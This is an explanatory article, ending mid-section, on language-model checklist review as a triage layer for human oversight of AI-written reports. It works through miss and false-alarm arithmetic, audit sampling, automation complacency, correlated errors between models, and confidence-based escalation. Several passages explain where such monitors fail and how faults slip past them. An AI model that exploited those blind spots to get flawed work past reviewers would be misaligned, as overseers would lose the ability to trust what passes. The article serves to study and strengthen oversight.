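# Checklist Review by Language Models as a Triage Layer for Human Oversight

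## What checklist review by a language model is

In checklist review, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, goes through a long text piece by piece and answers a list of specific questions about each piece. If any answer points to a problem, the model flags that piece for a person to read; otherwise it clears the piece. People who use the method this way call it triage, after the hospital practice of sorting patients by urgency before a doctor sees them.

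The main reason to use checklist review is the volume of AI output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that this volume could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow. It cites a prediction by the AI company Anthropic that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as the company's model, Claude, writes it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that people cannot approve every action taken by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long chains of actions on their own. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and lists AI-assisted oversight among the ways to organise those decisions. Checklist review is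 one form of AI-assisted oversight.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI research agent has run a series of experiments on a small language model and written a 20-section report about them. A laboratory wants to know whether it can rely on the report and has one scientist with a free afternoon to check it.

Software splits the report at its section headings. The laboratory has written six yes/no questions to check in every section, including whether each figure matches the experiment's log files, whether the section mentions failed runs, and whether it gives the date of the test. Six questions for each of 20 sections make 120 items. An item is any unit that gets its own check. Here it is one question about one section, but in other settings it may be a single claim or a contract clause.

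For each checklist item, the model records an answer and quotes the passage that supports it. For example, if Section 7 states that accuracy rose in all five runs but the log shows a fall in one, the model answers "no" to the question about figures and quotes both lines. The scientist can then judge the flag without rereading the section.

Working tools follow much the same steps. *CheckSupport* (2026) describes a program that fills in the checklists authors submit to journals with their manuscripts. The program reads the manuscript in windows of 5,000 characters and extracts the most relevant text for each part of the checklist. It then gives the model one checklist item at a time, with the extract and up to 1,000 characters of further context. The designers separated the items so that an error in one answer cannot spread to the next. But all the items in one part of the checklist share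 an extract, so a passage missed during extraction is probably missing for all of them. *Gavel* (2026), a study of how to evaluate summaries of legal cases, also tried its method on medical reviews averaging about 60,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). It split each review at headings such as background, methods and results, and treated each section as a separate document.

Splitting a text for review can hide contradictions between its sections. If section 4 of the agent's report puts the number of test questions at 500 and section 17 puts it at 400, a model that is given one section at a time can't detect the discrepancy unless one of the checklist questions includes the other figure. This is the basic tradeoff in decomposed review, which means checking a text item by item and combining the answers. The alternative, holistic review, judges the whole text in one pass and gives one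 verdict or score.

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) presents a software library that offers the common ways to combine the answers. The simplest is the pass rate, the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions. A weighted version gives each question an importance between 0 and 100 and divides the weights of the passed questions by the total weight. The choice matters a good deal for triage. A section with a false figure and a section with a missing date each fail one question in six, so both have a pass rate of 83%. If the question about figures has a weight of 100 and the other five have 10 each, the section with the false figure scores 50 out of 150, or 33%, while the section with the missing date scores 140 out of 150, or 93%. A laboratory can also flag every failed item instead of averaging. That is usually the better rule here, because the scientist needs to know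 where to look and an average only grades the text as a whole.

In the last step, the laboratory sets a threshold for how suspicious an item must look to be flagged, using the confidence that the library can attach to each answer. A strict threshold produces few flags, most of them correct. Loosening it catches more problems but wastes more of the scientist's time. If 15 items are flagged, the scientist reads the passages behind those 15 but not the passages behind the other 105.

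### What the person reads

The procedure does not require the laboratory to leave those 105 items unread. The laboratory could use the same answers in two other ways, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish between the uses.

Radiologists use the term "rule-out" for the arrangement in the example, where a person reads only what the model flagged. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* discusses it for breast screening, where more than 99% of examinations show no cancer and radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images. Software that picks out the very low-risk images could spare radiologists from reading them. The scientist could instead read all 20 sections, either with the flags shown in the margin or without any marks but in the model's order, from most to least suspicious.

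These uses differ in what happens after a miss, meaning a real problem in an item that the model cleared. Suppose section 12 contains an invented result and the model doesn't flag it. Under rule-out, nobody reads section 12, and the invented result stands. If the model only puts flags in the margin, the scientist still reads the section and may catch the error, although the lack of a flag may also make her read it faster. If the model only sets the reading order, she reaches section 12 late, and the harm is a delay. But if she runs out of time before she reaches it, section 12 goes unread, just as it would under rule-out.

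American medical regulation makes these distinctions explicit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) covers software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans. The software does not mark any location in the image and "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and ordinary care remains the default for every patient. The FDA (2020) explained in a separate rule that software that helps a reader detect abnormalities belongs to a different class. Changing the reading order alone can save a lot of time. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review article, cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19.

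The FDA still lists risks for software that only sets the order in which clinicians read scans. An urgent scan that the software fails to prioritise may wait too long, and prioritising one scan delays other patients. Clinicians may also start to treat the alert as a diagnosis. The same risk applies to the review of AI-written text, where no regulator enforces the difference between setting the reading order and making the decision. A busy team can gradually stop reading everything and read only the top of the list.

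*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) reports an audit that used language models to route web pages and draft findings, and treated all their outputs as signals for review, never as final legal or medical determinations. This protects well against false alarms, because someone checks each flag before acting on it, but it doesn't help when the routing step keeps a faulty page away from closer review.

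### Terms for right and wrong flags

Every item either has a real problem or is sound, and the model either flags it or clears it. That gives four outcomes:

| | Item has a real problem | Item is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the item | Caught problem | False alarm |
| Model clears the item | Miss | Correct clearance |

Someone has to judge which column an item belongs in. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that medical researchers used to call this judgment the gold standard and now increasingly call it the "reference standard", because it can be wrong. For a text, the reference standard is usually the verdict of experts who have read it closely, and experts disagree. Some evaluations use a second model instead of experts, which costs less but provides weaker evidence. The German website audit included a 300-page test with a Gemini model as the main reviewer,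 and *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* states that this was not a human reference standard.

Two of the usual measures come from the columns of the table. Sensitivity, which legal and machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real problems that the model flags. Specificity is the share of sound items that the model clears. Two more measures come from the rows. Precision is the share of flags that are real problems, and the elusion rate is the share of cleared items that have a real problem. Prevalence is the share of all items that have a real problem, and it does not depend on the model's review.

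*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the column measures, sensitivity and specificity, are generally considered stable for a given test, while the row measures, which medicine calls predictive values, change with prevalence. A precision figure from a batch of careless reports therefore does not apply to a batch of careful ones. When problems are rare, nearly all cleared items are sound whatever the model does, so the elusion rate can be low even when the model misses most of the problems.

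The measures also differ in how much extra reading they require. Precision requires almost none, since people read the flagged items anyway, but the elusion rate requires reading some of what the model cleared. Lawyers who sort documents for lawsuits have a routine for this. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, which documents a program for that work, defines the rate for documents that the software has predicted to be irrelevant and no person has coded. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, a professional body in the same field, describes the test, which uses a random sample from all the documents that nobody was going to read or hand over. The general name for such a sample is an audit sample.

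Without an audit sample, an overseer who reads only the flags cannot tell whether a lack of flags means that the text has no problems or that the screen missed them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes that developers relax approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability, but an overseer cannot establish that reliability from flags alone.

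Automation complacency is people checking less because an automated aid is also monitoring. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds that most definitions also require the reduced checking to cause failures. Automation bias is a person following an aid's wrong advice, or overlooking a problem because the aid didn't flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard labels for these errors, commission and omission respectively.

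Omission is the more worrying of the two for triage, because most items in a typical text get no flag. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* mentions reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A checklist adds another difficulty because the model looks for what the questions cover. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that if a narrowly instructed medical model leaves out a finding, the clinician can be expected not to recover it independently, because of automation bias.

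### Where the idea came from

Two papers from the early 2020s shaped much of the current method. Their success rates are dated because they come from models several generations old, but their designs are still instructive.

A long answer is seldom entirely true or entirely false, so *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks each piece of information separately. In biographies written by ChatGPT, the average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The researchers split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT's was 58%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic checker, whose scores came within two percentage points of the human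 ones.

That figure describes the total, but triage depends on individual verdicts. As the checker, ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model, but most of its errors were unsupported facts it marked as supported, which would be misses in a screen. The smaller model often came closer to the right total because its errors in the two directions cancelled out. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the checker is imperfect on individual judgments and that the score ignores omissions. One of their examples is a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she became queen. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the original assumption that every fact counts equally, which is reasonable for comparing models but a poor guide to what a reader with limited time should check.

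The other precursor used model-written critiques to help human reviewers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticize short summaries. Paid raters then looked for flaws in the summaries, either alone or with eight of the models' critiques. Raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws and took little extra time, though most of the additional flaws were minor. The researchers also asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Unassisted raters found that flaw 27% of the time and assisted raters 45%, so even assisted raters missed it more than half the time.

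The raters in that experiment could read whatever they liked in addition to the critiques. The result therefore supports showing flags to a reader, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody reads the unflagged part. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognise that an answer was flawed but fail to describe the flaw. This is a difficulty for any scheme that relies on the model to point to a passage.

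Current tools review documents hundreds of times as long as the summaries in the 2022 experiment, which ran to a paragraph at most, or the biographies in the 2023 paper, which ran to about 150 tokens. The range of questions has also grown. The FActScore checker checked only whether a source supported a fact, whereas the library from Zhou and Tan packages ten published methods for generating and scoring checklists. Researchers now also use checklists to train models, although Zhou and Tan cite a 2025 study by Furuhashi and colleagues that found checklists not consistently useful. Tests have become harder too. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) judged the tasks in the 2022 experiment relatively simple and assembled flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in each. On some of these sets,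 experts still outperformed the best models of early 2025.

A laboratory should therefore trust the 105 items that its scientist never read only if the model flags the right items and people respond well both to the flags and to their absence.

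## How misses, false alarms and rarity decide what a screen is worth

A screen's value depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence of problems in the material. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has 1,000 AI-written reports of 20 sections each, and 1% of the 20,000 sections have a real problem. Each section counts as one item, however many questions the checklist has. The model's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 95%.

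Of the 20,000 sections, 200 are faulty. The model flags 160 of these and misses 40. It also raises 990 false alarms, by flagging 5% of the 19,800 sound sections, and clears the other 18,810. The laboratory's scientists therefore receive 1,150 flags, only 160 of which are correct, so precision is about 14%. Of the 18,850 cleared sections, 40 are faulty, an elusion rate of about 0.2%.

The same steps give two general formulas:

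precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

elusion rate = [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence] ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) use the first formula to explain why accurate medical tests can mislead. They describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV test was repeatedly positive. The test had almost 100% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, but only about 0.02% of women like her had the virus, so the chance that she was infected was around 4%.

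The next table keeps the laboratory's model the same and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Faulty sections | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Elusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 999 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 990 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 900 | 64% | 2.3% |

At 10% prevalence nearly two flags in three are right, but at 0.1% the scientists open more than 60 flagged sections for each real problem. The elusion rate falls with the prevalence even though the model misses one problem in five in every row, so it helps to compare the elusion rate with the prevalence. A tool that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate equal to the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, the screen therefore reduces the share of faulty sections among those left unread from 1% to 0.2%.

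Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a model can be 99% accurate on rare events and detect none of them. In the laboratory's batch, a tool that cleared every section would be 99% accurate, while the screen that catches 160 problems is only 95% accurate.

A quicker way to get the first formula's result is to use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the model flags a faulty item than a sound one. Here the ratio is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. Before screening, the odds that a section is faulty are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by 16, making them 16 to 99, which is a probability of 14%, as before. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) applies this method to tools that predict whether defendants will commit violence before trial, and derives a "99-to-1 rule"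 that at 1% prevalence, flags are right at least half the time only if the likelihood ratio is at least 99. To reach that ratio with the same 80% sensitivity, the laboratory's model would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.8%.

Measured results for language models at this level of rarity come mostly from screening for literature reviews, where the model looks for relevant papers instead of faults. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) tested a Gemini model on five collections of titles and abstracts in which 0.5% to 2% of records were relevant. Sensitivity was between 94% and 100%, and the model missed only four relevant records across the 16,645 it screened. Precision was between 2% and 15%. The model was instructed to include a paper when in doubt, which helps explain both the high sensitivity and the low precision.

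The same arithmetic applies to AI-written reports, but a language model's sensitivity and specificity can vary widely, whereas a medical test's may be stable. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) lists earlier results in which GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99.6% on one literature review, but 88% and 86% on another. The likelihood ratio was about 200 on the first review and about 6 on the second. At 1% prevalence, those ratios give precisions of 67% and 6%. GPT-4 is several generations old, but a laboratory still has good reason to measure both rates on its own reports before relying on either.

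Even estimating how many sections have problems requires human labels. The model flags 5.75% of the sections, nearly six times the real prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes correcting such raw scores with a set of items that people have labelled. The simplest correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flag rate and divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one: (5.75% − 5%) ÷ 0.75 = 1%. When problems are rare, a small error in the specificity can change this estimate a lot. If the true specificity were 94.5% instead of 95%, the same flag rate would imply a prevalence of only about 0.3%.

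### From sections to whole reports

Some laboratories will want any flag to send the whole report to a person. A faultless report then gets through only if the model clears all 20 of its sections. If errors in different sections are independent, the chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the other 64% go to a person unnecessarily. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* describes the same effect in laboratory medicine. The normal range for a blood test excludes 5% of results by definition, so a patient who has 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result.

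To cut the share of faultless reports flagged to 5%, the screen would need a specificity of about 99.7% for each section (the twentieth root of 0.95). Each question added to the checklist makes this harder, because it can raise false alarms of its own. With six questions for each section, and a 5% false-alarm rate for each question instead of each section, 99.8% of faultless reports would get at least one flag.

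Measuring sensitivity by whole report can also make a screen look better than it is. Suppose a report has one faulty section, which the model flags 80% of the time. The chance that it flags anything in the report is 92%, because false alarms in other sections also count. A developer could therefore quote 80% sensitivity for sections or 92% for reports when describing the same model. When the only flags are false alarms, they are still useful if the reviewer reads the whole report carefully, but if she checks only the flagged passages, she misses the fault.

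Errors are rarely independent, though. A report in an unusual style may trigger false alarms throughout. In *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025) simulated correlated results for two blood tests, each with a normal range that covers 95% of healthy people. With independent results, 9.75% of healthy people would fall outside at least one range. That figure fell to about 9.5% at a correlation of 0.3, 9.0% at 0.5 and 7.8% at 0.8, so with two tests even strong correlation reduced false alarms only slightly. The effect is much larger for the laboratory's 20-section reports in the extreme case, where the model flags either every section of a faultless report or none. Then 5% of faultless reports get a flag, compared with 64% if errors were independent.

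Correlation gathers false alarms into fewer reports without reducing their average number per section. It also gathers misses, which makes it more likely that all the faults in a report go unflagged. If a report has two faulty sections, independent errors would leave both unflagged 4% of the time. If the model misses both for the same reason, such as a type of fault that no question covers, the figure can be as high as 20%.

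### Adding the reader

A person still has to recognise the problem behind a flag, and may also read some of what the model cleared. Overall detection is therefore:

sensitivity × catch rate on flagged items + (1 − sensitivity) × share of cleared items read × catch rate on those items

When nobody reads the cleared items, the second term is zero and the formula becomes a product. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, make this point about document searches in lawsuits. If keyword filtering finds 70% of the relevant documents, software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the relevant documents that reach them, the whole process finds only 42%. They accuse vendors of quoting only the software's figure. Multiplying the rates is exact when each is measured on the relevant documents that survived the previous step. Rates from separate tests give the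 right product only if the steps err independently.

The laboratory example uses invented rates, though experiments on reviewers have measured real ones. A scientist catches 60% of the problems when she reads without a model. With a model, she catches 90% in flagged sections but only 30% in cleared ones, because the lack of a flag makes her complacent. The invented rates give the following results.

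| Arrangement | Sections read | Problems found, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything without the model | 20,000 | 120 |
| Read everything with flags shown | 20,000 | 156 |
| Read only the flagged sections | 1,150 | 144 |
| Read a random selection of the same size | 1,150 | 7 |

Reading only the flags finds more problems than unaided reading of the whole batch, for about 6% of the reading. This depends on the model's sensitivity. With flags shown and everything read, detection is 90% of the flagged problems plus 30% of the missed ones, and it equals the unaided 60% when sensitivity is 50%. Below that, the harm from complacency outweighs the help from the flags. If nobody reads the cleared sections, sensitivity has to reach 67%, since 90% of 67% is 60%. In general, the break-even sensitivity is:

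(unaided catch rate − share read × catch rate on cleared items) ÷ (catch rate on flagged items − share read × catch rate on cleared items)

The 90% catch rate on flagged sections is the most questionable assumption. At 14% precision, the scientist sees about six false alarms for every real problem, so she may start to dismiss flags, including some that are right. If her catch rate on flagged sections fell to 70%, the break-even sensitivity would rise to 75% when she reads everything and 86% when she reads only the flagged sections. The laboratory's screen, with 80% sensitivity, would then do worse than unaided reading if she read only the flagged sections.

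Most laboratories also can't realistically read all 20,000 sections unaided. If there is time for only 1,150, the screen should be compared with reading 1,150 sections chosen at random. Those would contain about 12 of the 200 problems, and the scientist would catch about 7. With the same assumed catch rates, a screen that flagged 1,150 sections would beat random reading even if its sensitivity were only 4%. A mediocre screen can therefore be very useful when people could read little anyway, but harmful when it replaces a full reading. For example, with a sensitivity of 50%, reading only the flagged sections would find 45% of the problems. Random reading would find more than that if people could read over three-quarters of the material.

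### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad misses and false alarms are, and they are seldom equally bad. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) treats false alarms as preferable to misses in literature reviews because a person will presumably catch them when reading the full papers. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, take a similar view of patient messages, where underrating an emergency usually does more harm than overrating a mild complaint.

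The laboratory can quantify this preference. If missing a problem is as bad as having to read 100 extra sections, and the scientist catches 90% of the problems in flagged sections, then a section is worth reading whenever the chance that it is faulty exceeds 1 in 90, or 1.1%, which is barely above the average for the batch. A precision of 14% therefore does not mean that the model flags too many sections, and the laboratory should probably flag more.

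The laboratory should decide how far to loosen the threshold by the precision of the additional flags, not the average precision. Suppose a looser threshold raises sensitivity from 80% to 88% and lowers specificity from 95% to 90%. The model catches 16 more problems and raises 990 more false alarms. Average precision falls from 14% to 8%, but only 1.6% of the new flags are correct. That is still above the 1.1% limit, so the change is worthwhile. If avoiding an undetected problem were worth only 50 readings, the limit would be 2.2% and the laboratory should keep the original threshold.

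This calculation requires roughly correct probabilities, so a model's stated confidence may need rescaling first. Rescaling helps set the threshold, but it can't make the model better at telling faulty sections from sound ones. Pollanen proves that if rescaling keeps the items in the same order, the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold doesn't change.

Often the laboratory's reading time is fixed, so it can't freely choose a threshold. Instead, it ranks the sections by suspicion, and the scientist reads from the top until the time runs out. Researchers commonly measure rankings with the AUROC, the chance that a random faulty item ranks as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. But the AUROC averages over the whole ranking, including the sections below the top that the scientist doesn't read.

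Two invented models show how far AUROC can mislead. Model A places 60% of the faulty sections at the very top and scatters the rest at random, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Model B spreads all the faulty sections evenly among the most suspicious fifth of the sound ones, which gives 0.90. If the scientist can read 400 sections, she will see about 121 faulty ones with model A and about 19 with model B, despite model B's higher AUROC. If she can read 4,160, she will see all 200 with model B and about 136 with model A.

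Romero-Brufau and colleagues give a similar example with two illustrative hospital warning scores. The first has a higher AUROC than the second (0.93 versus 0.88) and a higher sensitivity (85% versus 70%). But it produces 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients, and about one in nine is right, while the second produces six, and about a third are right. The researchers consider the second score more manageable. They also accept precision well below 50% when an alert needs only a brief check and a missed patient may die. A laboratory whose scientists can read a flagged passage in a minute is in much the same position.

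*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in a competition to detect early neoplasia, abnormal growth that can become cancer, in images of the oesophagus. The organisers scored systems at 100 normal images to one abnormal image. One team's system had an AUROC of 0.95 on its own training data and 0.77 on a separate development set. At the threshold that caught 90% of the abnormal images in that set, its precision was 1.1%, hardly better than picking images at random. Another team's precision when catching 90% of abnormal images was 1.5% in development and 16.3% on the full data, where abnormal images were much more common, while its AUROC stayed close to 0.82.

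Some researchers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve for rare problems instead. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this measure isn't generally superior and can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more frequent. A more direct solution is to report performance at the threshold people will use. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activity, reports the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate because this can matter more when monitoring is expensive. For a laboratory with a fixed amount of time, the equivalent is the share of all problems that fall within the sections it can read.

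### Estimating what the screen missed

The calculations so far treat the 40 misses as known, but in practice the laboratory has to estimate them from an audit sample of the 18,850 cleared sections. If readers find no faults in a sample of n sections, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate is about 3 ÷ n, because at that rate a sample of n would contain no faults only about 5% of the time. *Missing data as data* attributes this approximation, called the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

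A sample of 1,500 cleared sections with no faults therefore puts the elusion rate at no more than about 0.2%. That allows up to about 38 misses among the 18,850 cleared sections, so with 160 problems caught, sensitivity could still be as low as 81%. The audit would also take more reading than the 1,150 flags did. When problems are rare, showing that a screen misses few of them takes a lot of reading. Doubling the sample to 3,000, still with no faults, would raise the lower limit on sensitivity only to about 90%.

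With 40 misses in this batch's pile, a random sample of 1,500 sections would contain about three of them on average, and would contain none only about 4% of the time. If the readers found exactly three, the best estimate would be 38 misses in the pile, but the upper limit would be about 97, so sensitivity could be as low as 62%.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack object that such samples estimate recall only coarsely, with a margin several times larger than the quoted one. A two-point margin can be far too wide when problems are rare. In the laboratory's batch, an elusion rate of 2% would mean 377 misses, more than the total number of faulty sections.

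The rule of three also assumes that readers recognise every fault in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that anyone who reports zero events must first ask how thorough the search for them was. If the scientist catches only 60% of the faults in the sections she audits, her sample of 1,500 sections counts as 900, and the limit rises from 38 misses to about 63. She may catch even fewer if she knows that the model cleared every section she audits. Grossman and Cormack compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but read the answers from its questioner. The laboratory can avoid this by mixing the cleared sections with flagged ones and not telling her which are which.

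It must also set the sample size before anyone reads the sample. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, examined a common practice in lawsuits, where a team estimates recall after each batch and stops the first time the estimate reaches the target. They proved that true recall then falls short of the target on average. In their simplified example, true recall averages about 45% when the target is 50% and the sample contains ten relevant documents. A laboratory makes the same mistake if it keeps drawing new audit samples until one shows no faults, then reports only that one. If each sample had a 4% chance of passing the batch with 40 misses, that batch would pass within five attempts about 18% of the time.

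### Blind spots that people and models share

The last catch rate in the formula for overall detection applies to faults that the model missed, which may not be typical. Suppose that a scientist who reads everything unaided catches 60% of faults overall, but 70% of those the model flags and 20% of those it misses. If she then read every cleared section with full attention, she would recover 8 of the 40 misses, rather than the 24 expected from her average rate. If she instead caught 55% of the faults the model flags and 80% of those it misses, her overall rate would still be 60%, but she would recover 32. A laboratory that knows only the two average rates can't tell whether reading the cleared sections is worth her time.

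Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose a way to test whether clinicians and a model make errors on the same cases before a hospital adopts the model. Clinicians record their own diagnosis first, the model works on the same case, and evaluators score both against a reference standard. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases. The overlap in the example is 2.1 times that, so the hospital can't count on one to catch the other's errors.

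Some overlap in errors is likely because certain cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of the same program written independently and ran a million tests on each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In breast screening, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. However, a 2025 study of 2,133 short medical cases found that physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than models' errors differed from one another. Adding a human reader may therefore help more than adding a second model.

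The overlap also depends on whether the clinician or the model answers first. Amoei and colleagues report an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which the model repeated all of the clinician's listed diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first. Measuring overlap also takes many cases. They suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number that independence predicts. At the error rates in their example, even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Their proposal is conceptual, and they know of no hospital that has published such an audit.

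A second model costs much less than a second reader, so laboratories will be tempted to use one. Suppose the laboratory accepted a flag from either model. If the second model had the same miss and false-alarm rates as the first and erred independently, misses would fall from 40 to 8 and false alarms would rise from 990 to about 1,930. If both models missed the same sections, the misses would stay at 40.

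The evidence partly supports the worse case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, and more so when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability increases. This trend is not fully explained, but harder questions account for little of it. Using another type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and cheaper "decision models" tended to make the same errors when scoring work against a rubric.

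Shared errors are also hard to detect, because two models that agree raise no flag. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests for them by giving both models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. Agreement can also be more reliable for one verdict than another. When Zhou and Li had two models sort 300 patient messages, agreement that a patient could manage at home was reliable, but agreement that a clinician should review the message urgently wasn't. This is better for a screen than the reverse, although a test of this size reveals little about rare, dangerous misses.

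### Judging only when confident

Selective judging offers more formal assurance. The model gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, and people decide the rest. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set the threshold so that the accepted verdicts carry a statistical guarantee. Their models compared pairs of answers or summaries and predicted which one people would prefer.

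The method starts with a calibration set, usually 500 comparisons that people have already judged. Starting with the strictest threshold, the researchers count how often the model disagrees with the human majority on the cases it accepts. They then calculate an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate and check whether it is below the permitted level, for example 10%. If it is, they loosen the threshold a little and repeat, stopping before the limit goes above 10%. They use the upper limit because a low observed rate may be luck. If the model accepts 300 cases and disagrees on 25, the observed rate is 8.3%, but the limit is above 10% and the threshold fails. With 20 disagreements, it passes. In their experiments, the procedure allowed a 10% chance that a misleading calibration set would make the guarantee fail.

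Jung and colleagues estimated a model's confidence by prompting it several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaging the results, because the confidence the model stated itself tended to be too high. Cheap models judged first and passed uncertain cases to stronger ones. With a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the system met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials and gave a verdict on 56% of cases. GPT-4 never met the target when it had to judge every case. The models are old, but the procedure works with any model. People would still have to read the cases left without a verdict, which at the same acceptance rate would be about 8,900 of the laboratory's 20,000 sections.

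The guarantee rests on assumptions that a laboratory should check. One is that the calibration cases come from the same source as the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this, in which the calibration answers and the new answers came from different AI models, and the guarantee still held in more than 90% of trials. Another is that disagreement tends to fall as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that with GPT-4 as the judge, higher confidence didn't always bring more agreement. They trained a separate estimator to rank cases by confidence, and it met the target more often. In both papers the target is agreement with people, so errors that people share with the model count as successes.

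Rarity causes a more serious difficulty for triage. The guarantee covers the average accepted verdict, and nearly all of the laboratory's sections are sound. A model that confidently cleared every section would agree with perfect human reviewers 99% of the time and meet a 90% or 95% target while missing all 200 problems. *SCOPE* (2026), a later method that limits the expected share of errors among accepted verdicts, has the same weakness.

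A laboratory that wants a guarantee against misses has to calibrate on faulty sections. To be 95% confident that sensitivity is above 80%, it needs a random sample of at least 14 faulty sections, and the model must flag every one. At 1% prevalence, people would have to read about 1,400 sections to find 14 faulty ones. A calibration set of 500 sections would contain about five.

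## Benchmarks that compare item-by-item checking with whole-text judging

Checking a text item by item, instead of judging it whole, might make a model better at telling faulty text from sound text, which changing the threshold for flagging a text cannot do. Researchers have compared the two approaches many times, but most measured how closely the model's grades matched human grades, and few measured how many faults it found.

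### Grades and agreement

A common way to grade text with a language model is to ask for a score from 1 to 5 for a quality such as coherence. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaced these scales with yes/no questions. People divided each quality into narrower parts and wrote a question for each, such as whether all words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then added variations and filtered out unsuitable questions. The score was the share of "yes" answers. Twelve models graded summaries and chatbot replies with both the checklist and rating scales.

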